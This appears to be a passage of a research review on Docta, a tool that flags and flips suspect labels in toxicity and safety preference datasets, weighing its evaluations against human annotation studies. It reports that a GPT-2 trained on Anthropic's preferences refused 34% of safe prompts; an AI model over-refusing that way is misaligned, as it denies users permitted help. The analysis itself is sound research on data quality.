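All of these figures treat one set of answers as correct. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) usefully distinguishes annotation errors from human label variation. An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a software fault. Human label variation occurs when people read a text properly and still judge it differently.

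Zhu and colleagues count inconsistent standards as a source of label errors, along with careless mistakes. In their example, some annotators call a post harmful only if it contains openly offensive words, while others also object to milder trolling. There is a practical case for this, since a developer building a filter has to pick one standard, and labels that follow several will train it badly even if every labeller was careful. But then somebody has to choose the standard openly, and Docta in effect leaves the choice to the majority label among similar texts.

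The clearest case of labels that are right by one standard and wrong by another is Anthropic's own collection. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random sample of about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two, and sorted them by how the assistant behaved:

| Category | Share | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 43.7% | answers the harmful request or insults a minority group |
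| Unhelpful | 44.5% | misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense |
| Acceptable | 11.8% | refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm |

The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, and only one of them read each conversation, so another group might sort some differently. The overall result would probably be similar, because the researchers found so few replies acceptable.

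When Zhu's group split the pairs, they labelled every chosen conversation harmless. By the standard of Chehbouni and colleagues, 43.7% of those labels are wrong. Chosen conversations make up half of the split data, so about 22% of all its labels would be wrong even if every label in the rejected half were right. Docta flagged 15.11%. Yet the crowdworkers may have made no mistakes, because often both replies were bad, which Chehbouni and colleagues call an "illusion of choice". Reversing the labels on such a pair would reward the more harmful reply, and leaving them alone still rewards a harmful one.

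The unhelpful replies cause a different problem, which label cleaning doesn't fix. Chehbouni and colleagues trained small language models to write replies, using Anthropic's preferences unmodified. One of them, a version of GPT-2, refused 61% of unsafe prompts after training on the full collection, but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its replies, compared with 0.1% when it was trained only on the helpfulness part. The researchers think this is probably because many of the preferred replies are confused. Most of those preferences could still be correct, since a confused reply can be better than the one it was compared with.

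#### Careful people who disagree

For toxicity, some of the best evidence comes from the same comments that Docta cleaned. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three groups of American raters judge 25,500 of the Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the third as neither. All the raters had passed a screening test, and each group rated every comment five times.

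On about 12% of the comments, the average rating from the African American or the LGBTQ group differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Two random groups of five raters would sometimes differ that much too, so identity doesn't explain all of these differences. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those where the averages matched. The disagreements went in both directions and the overall differences between groups were small, so the disagreements can't be explained by one group being too sensitive.

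Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested more directly whether carelessness explained disagreements. They used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The crowdworkers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. If they disagreed because they read carelessly, they should have highlighted different words. But when one crowdworker called a post hateful and another called it offensive, more than half of the words they highlighted were the same in 58% of pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These crowdworkers seem to have noticed the same thing and differed over how bad it was. Muhumuza and colleagues caution that, with three labels per post, they can't tell whether any particular disagreement was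 a mistake.

Preference pairs show a similar pattern. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their three annotators disagreed most, and attributed only 2% to a plain mistake in the original label, 37% to different thresholds, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. These shares exclude the pairs on which the annotators agreed that the crowdworker had chosen wrongly, where plain mistakes are probably more common.

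Docta can't distinguish a mistake from a considered minority view, because both appear as a label that differs from those on similar comments. If only a few raters recognise a coded insult and label it toxic, while most similar comments are labelled "non-toxic", the tool will tend to flag those raters' labels as errors, even though they deserve the most attention.

Docta flags the toxicity labels of about 96,000 of the two million comments. At the rates from the larger human check, changing them all would correct about 40,000 labels and make about 56,000 wrong, nearly all by labelling harmless comments toxic. Zhu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that changing accurate labels could add errors and make a model's biases worse, but their warning that Docta may "occasionally" recommend a wrong correction is too mild for toxicity.

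## Does training on the changed labels give better models?

Zhu and colleagues trained the same model twice on each dataset, once on the raw labels and once on the cleaned ones, and compared the results. They used BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, as classifiers for all eleven datasets. They also trained Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, to pick the more harmful of two conversations. GPT-2 and Llama 2 can write text, but in these experiments they only chose between two labels. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the cleaned labels or test what one would write.

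The models trained on cleaned labels nearly always scored higher. The size of the gain depends on which labels count as correct in the test.

### Four sets of answers

| Test | Labels that count as right |
|---|---|
| Matched | Raw labels for the model trained on raw labels, cleaned labels for the model trained on cleaned labels |
| Consensus | The shared label, on items where the raw and cleaned labels agree; all other items are left out |
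| ChatGPT-revised | The shared label where the two agree, ChatGPT's answer where they don't |
| Human-revised | In-house annotators' answers where the two disagree, on 2,000 comments, half of them flagged |

The two revised tests cover only the toxicity labels in Civil Comments.

Unreliable test labels are a problem for safety classifiers in general. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a review of 1,420 benchmark items where a classifier disagreed with the label. The classifier's developers blamed the label in 51.5% of cases and the classifier in 45.6%. They were judging their own product by their own rules, so the first figure may be too high. But in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators agreed with the original labels on only 72.5% of prompts from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and they disagreed in both directions. With labels like these, a gain of a few points may be due more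 to errors in the test than to a better model.

### Conversations: large gains that mostly disappear

For the four conversation datasets, the researchers measured accuracy. The table gives the gain from training on cleaned labels, in percentage points:

| Dataset | BERT, matched | BERT, consensus | GPT-2, matched | GPT-2, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| SafeRLHF | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
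| Anthropic Red-Team | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 19.1 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 9.3 |

On BeaverTails, BERT's accuracy rose from 88.44% to 92.14% in the matched test, but only from 91.64% to 92.05% on the consensus test set. If the test data had the same share of flagged labels as the full dataset (6.96%), these scores imply that BERT predicted the raw label for about 46% of the flagged items after training on raw labels, and the cleaned label for about 93% of them after training on cleaned labels. The flagged items would then account for about nine tenths of the 3.7-point gain in the matched test.

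That would happen even if many of Docta's changes were wrong, because Docta switches a label to match the labels of similar texts, which makes the label easier for a classifier to predict. The matched test therefore shows that the cleaned labels are more consistent, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate.

The consensus test set is fairer because it scores both models against the same answers. Zhu and colleagues argue that it also rules out bias from the cleaning algorithm, but some bias can remain because Docta still determines which items stay in the test, and it tends to keep those whose labels fit their neighbours. That probably favours a model trained on labels that Docta adjusted in the same way. The test also omits the items on which the two sets of training labels differ, so it can't show whether the changes were right.

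For BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and Red-Team, the consensus gains are between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The paper reports one score per model and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so some of these gains could be chance. They are also small compared with the disagreement among people. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that the annotators of BeaverTails agreed with one another about safety 81.68% of the time.

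Anthropic Harmless is the exception. On the consensus test set, BERT scored 48.01% after training on raw labels, which is about chance, and 63.16% after training on cleaned ones. Cleaning evidently made the labels learnable, but it mainly repaired the damage from splitting the pairs. Some of the gain might appear even if the raw labels were random. Docta would make neighbouring labels more alike, a classifier could learn the resulting pattern, and the consensus test set would keep the items that fit it.

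### Comments: finding the rare cases

Harmful comments are much rarer than harmless ones in Civil Comments, so a classifier could get high accuracy by calling everything harmless. The researchers used the F1 score instead. These are BERT's scores after training on raw and then cleaned labels:

| Category | Matched | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.83 → 73.49 | 72.52 → 74.28 |
| Severe toxicity | 7.86 → 46.48 | 8.25 → 26.53 |
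| Obscenity | 53.20 → 50.94 | 54.36 → 55.47 |
| Sexually explicit | 50.05 → 65.73 | 55.45 → 59.98 |
| Identity attacks | 49.81 → 69.34 | 55.35 → 64.76 |
| Insults | 69.85 → 71.39 | 71.92 → 73.69 |
| Threats | 34.24 → 60.75 | 37.62 → 50.95 |

Zhu and colleagues say that cleaned training data "consistently yields superior performance" in both tests. That isn't quite true, because the obscenity score fell in the matched test for both BERT and GPT-2 (from 51.46 to 50.62 for GPT-2). The rises and falls in the matched test don't show whether cleaning helped or did harm, because the models trained on the original and cleaned data were scored against different answers.

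The consensus gains are more interesting here than for the conversations, especially for severe toxicity and threats. BERT was almost useless for finding severe toxicity, with an F1 of 8.25, probably because it was trained on so few positive examples that it hardly ever predicted one. If Docta mostly added positive labels in this category, as it did for toxicity, the retrained model would predict severe toxicity more often and find more real cases. A developer might get much of the same benefit by keeping the raw labels and lowering the classifier's threshold for severe toxicity, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

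### Why do human-revised scores rise if people rejected most changes?

On the human-revised labels for toxicity, BERT's F1 rose from 47.33 to 53.89 and GPT-2's from 41.27 to 55.16. These gains look like the paper's best evidence that cleaning helps, although annotators had rejected 58.5% of the sampled changes, and one would expect training on those changes to make a classifier worse.

The two results can both be true, because F1 takes no account of the harmless comments that a classifier correctly leaves alone. The annotators' counts for the 1,000 flagged comments make this easy to see. They judged 366 of the comments toxic. Treating each set of labels as if it were a classifier's output gives:

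| Labels for the 1,000 flagged comments | Accuracy | F1 for toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 58.5% | 10.4 |
| Cleaned labels | 41.5% | 53.9 |
| "Toxic" for every comment | 36.6% | 53.6 |

The cleaned labels are wrong more often than the raw ones, yet their F1 score is five times as high. Labeling every comment toxic scores almost as well. The real test also includes 1,000 unflagged comments, so these figures don't carry over directly to BERT and GPT-2, but on half of that test, labels can be wrong more often and still get a higher F1 score.

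If the sampled changes are typical, cleaning raised the share of comments labelled toxic from about 14% to about 18%. Models trained on the cleaned labels may simply call more comments toxic, and so find more of the toxic ones but also raise more false alarms. Nobody has tested this. Separate figures for toxic comments found and false alarms would show whether it happens, but the paper reports only F1.

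With ChatGPT's answers in place of people's, BERT's F1 rose from 65.69 to 73.26 and GPT-2's from 61.41 to 71.41. BERT scored almost the same, 73.49, on Docta's own labels, so ChatGPT probably agreed with Docta on most disputed comments. The in-house annotators did not, and their answers should count for more because the question is what people find toxic.

### Llama 2 and the choice between two conversations

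The Llama 2 experiment avoids the damage from splitting pairs. The model received both conversations of each Anthropic Harmless pair together and predicted whether the second was more harmful. The researchers included every pair in both orders, so that the model couldn't do well by favouring one position.

Training on cleaned labels raised accuracy from 63.74% to 70.32% in the matched test and from 70.16% to 72.21% on the consensus test set. The consensus gain is larger than any for BeaverTails, SafeRLHF or Red-Team, and it concerns the question that Anthropic's crowdworkers actually answered.

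These scores don't fit the share of pairs that Docta flagged, though. The model trained on raw labels scored 63.74% on all test pairs and 70.16% on the undisputed ones. Even if it got every disputed pair wrong, at least 9% of the test pairs would have to be disputed to produce that gap, but Docta flagged only 5.4% of pairs. The test data may have contained unusually many flagged pairs, or the two scores may come from different samples.

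This experiment is the closest to chatbot training, because a reward model also learns which of two replies is better. Some later evidence suggests that reward models benefit from cleaner data. *SAFER* (2025) uses safety-related features inside a reward model to score preference pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved the safety results of two small Llama 3.2 reward models. Those models also judge text, and improving them doesn't guarantee a better chatbot.

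### Removing or flipping: a test on models that write

For models that generate text, the most useful evidence comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). The paper introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training language models on the cleaned data. Docta isn't one of the 13, but some of them switch suspect labels, as Docta does.

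Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four collections of preference pairs. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They scored the trained model's replies to new prompts with a reward model not used in the cleaning, and had GPT-4o compare 200 of these replies with those of a model trained on the original data.

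The method that did best overall was a majority vote. Six public reward models scored both replies in each pair, and the pair counted as suspect if more than half of them preferred the reply that the annotator had rejected. Yeh and Li then either removed the suspect pairs or flipped their labels. The average rewards were:

| Suspect pairs | Anthropic-HH | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
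|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6.001 | 6.318 | 4.109 | 6.509 |
| Removed | 7.287 | 8.478 | 4.253 | 6.834 |
| Flipped | 7.010 | 3.179 | 4.028 | 5.458 |

Removing the suspect pairs and flipping them both helped on Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's full preference collection. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing them gave a large gain, but flipping them cut the reward by half.

The pattern holds beyond majority voting. Five of the methods for finding suspect pairs were tested both with removing the pairs and with flipping their labels, which makes 20 comparisons over the four collections. Removing gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of them. Compared with leaving the data alone, removing helped in 13 cases and flipping in only three.

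There are reasons to be cautious about the PKU-SafeRLHF figures. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models marked as wrong cut the reward to 3.273, almost as far as flipping did. Those pairs are a subset of the ones whose removal raised it to 8.478, and Yeh and Li don't explain why removing fewer pairs lowered the reward. Reward models also did both the cleaning and the grading. The grader was a different model, but it may give high scores to the same kinds of replies as the six used for cleaning. GPT-4o's comparisons are some reassurance, since it rated the replies at least as good as the originals 77% of the time after removal and 55% after flipping. Two other reward models also ranked removal first and flipping last on this collection.

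On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal by majority vote raised the reward for all five base models that Yeh and Li tried, and for seven of the eight training algorithms. But these rewards measure the general quality of a reply, not how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

### Why flipping fails

Flipping a label helps if the annotator picked the wrong reply and the other one is good. If both replies are bad, as in the Anthropic pair about secretly recording a woman, the model learns to imitate a harmful reply whether or not the label is flipped. Removing the pair avoids this.

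Yeh and Li also read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, a general-purpose collection, and 50 that the vote had kept. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data. The replies were generic or made up, and switching the preference between them achieved nothing. Some suspect labels were correct, so flipping them made them wrong.

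Bad pairs seem to be very common in some safety data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini classify replies as safe or unsafe. It classified 82.2% of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, and 87.2% of the rejected replies in the single-exchange part of Anthropic's full collection as safe. The exact shares depend on the classifier and its rules, but they suggest why flipping labels did so much more harm on PKU-SafeRLHF. If most preferred replies there are unsafe, the rejected ones are often unsafe too, and flipping trains the model on a different unsafe reply. In Anthropic's collection, flipping more often makes a harmless reply the preferred one.

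Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", which is too strong, since an unsafe reply can still be safer than the other one. But they sensibly kept only pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, and removed the rest without flipping any labels. They didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so their results don't show how much the filtering helped.

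With two classes, Docta cleans the data by flipping the flagged labels. This reduces the number of errors only if more than half of those labels are wrong. Removing them lowers the error rate as long as flagged labels are wrong more often than unflagged ones, which is a much weaker condition. For toxicity, the annotators' answers suggest that flagged labels are wrong more often than unflagged ones, but less than half the time. If those answers are extrapolated to the whole dataset, about 20.0% of the labels are wrong without any changes, 20.8% after flipping the flagged ones and 18.9% after removing them. So a developer who wants to use Docta without checking its flags should probably delete the flagged comments.

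Deleting comments also has a drawback. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, and a tool that looks for labels unlike their neighbours' seems especially likely to remove them. Deleting a comment at least avoids training the model on the opposite of what the rater said.

### Liu's later work

Liu's group later used the same approach to choose training data for models that generate text. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024), Pang, Wei and colleagues started with 300,000 examples of instructions and replies. They had a language model rate the quality of each from 0 to 5. They used nearest neighbours to estimate a transition matrix for the ratings, as Docta does for labels, and corrected the ratings that looked wrong. Finally, they selected 10,000 highly rated examples, favouring unusual ones, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B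 on them.

With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, the average scores on five benchmarks were:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 300,000 examples | 57.7 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 57.4 |
| 10,000 chosen with the original ratings | 60.2 |
| 10,000 chosen with the corrected ratings | 61.4 |

Correcting the ratings brought modest gains of 1.2 points, and of 1.0 and 0.4 points with two weaker raters. Choosing good examples made a bigger difference than correcting the ratings. The corrections also carry less risk here than in Docta's cleaning step, because the model never trains on the rating itself. A wrong correction only makes the researchers keep a mediocre example or lose a good one.

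Pang and colleagues also discuss the method's weak points more openly than the Docta paper does. They found that corrections based on neighbours tended to lower high ratings towards the most common one, usually 3, so they limited how many ratings to change. They call the assumption of a single transition matrix "somewhat strong" and note that changing one word can reverse a text's meaning but barely change its embedding.

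*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of label errors to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Fine-tuning normally trains a model to predict every token in a reply, which the researchers treated as labelling every token "useful". That label must be wrong for stock phrases the model already knows. They scored each token by how much better a fine-tuned reference model predicts it than the original model does, and trained only on the top 60%.

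The method drops suspect tokens rather than correcting them. The better of its two versions raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 49.87 to 53.00 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 56.70 to 59.20 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other version did slightly better for Mistral 7B, raising the average from 54.12 to 55.20. Keeping a random 60% of tokens didn't improve any of the three models, so the choice of tokens matters. The method doesn't use a transition matrix, because the researchers knew of no workable way to estimate the error rate for tokens.

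The models in both studies write text, but the benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and languages other than English. Neither study measured whether the models refuse harmful requests.
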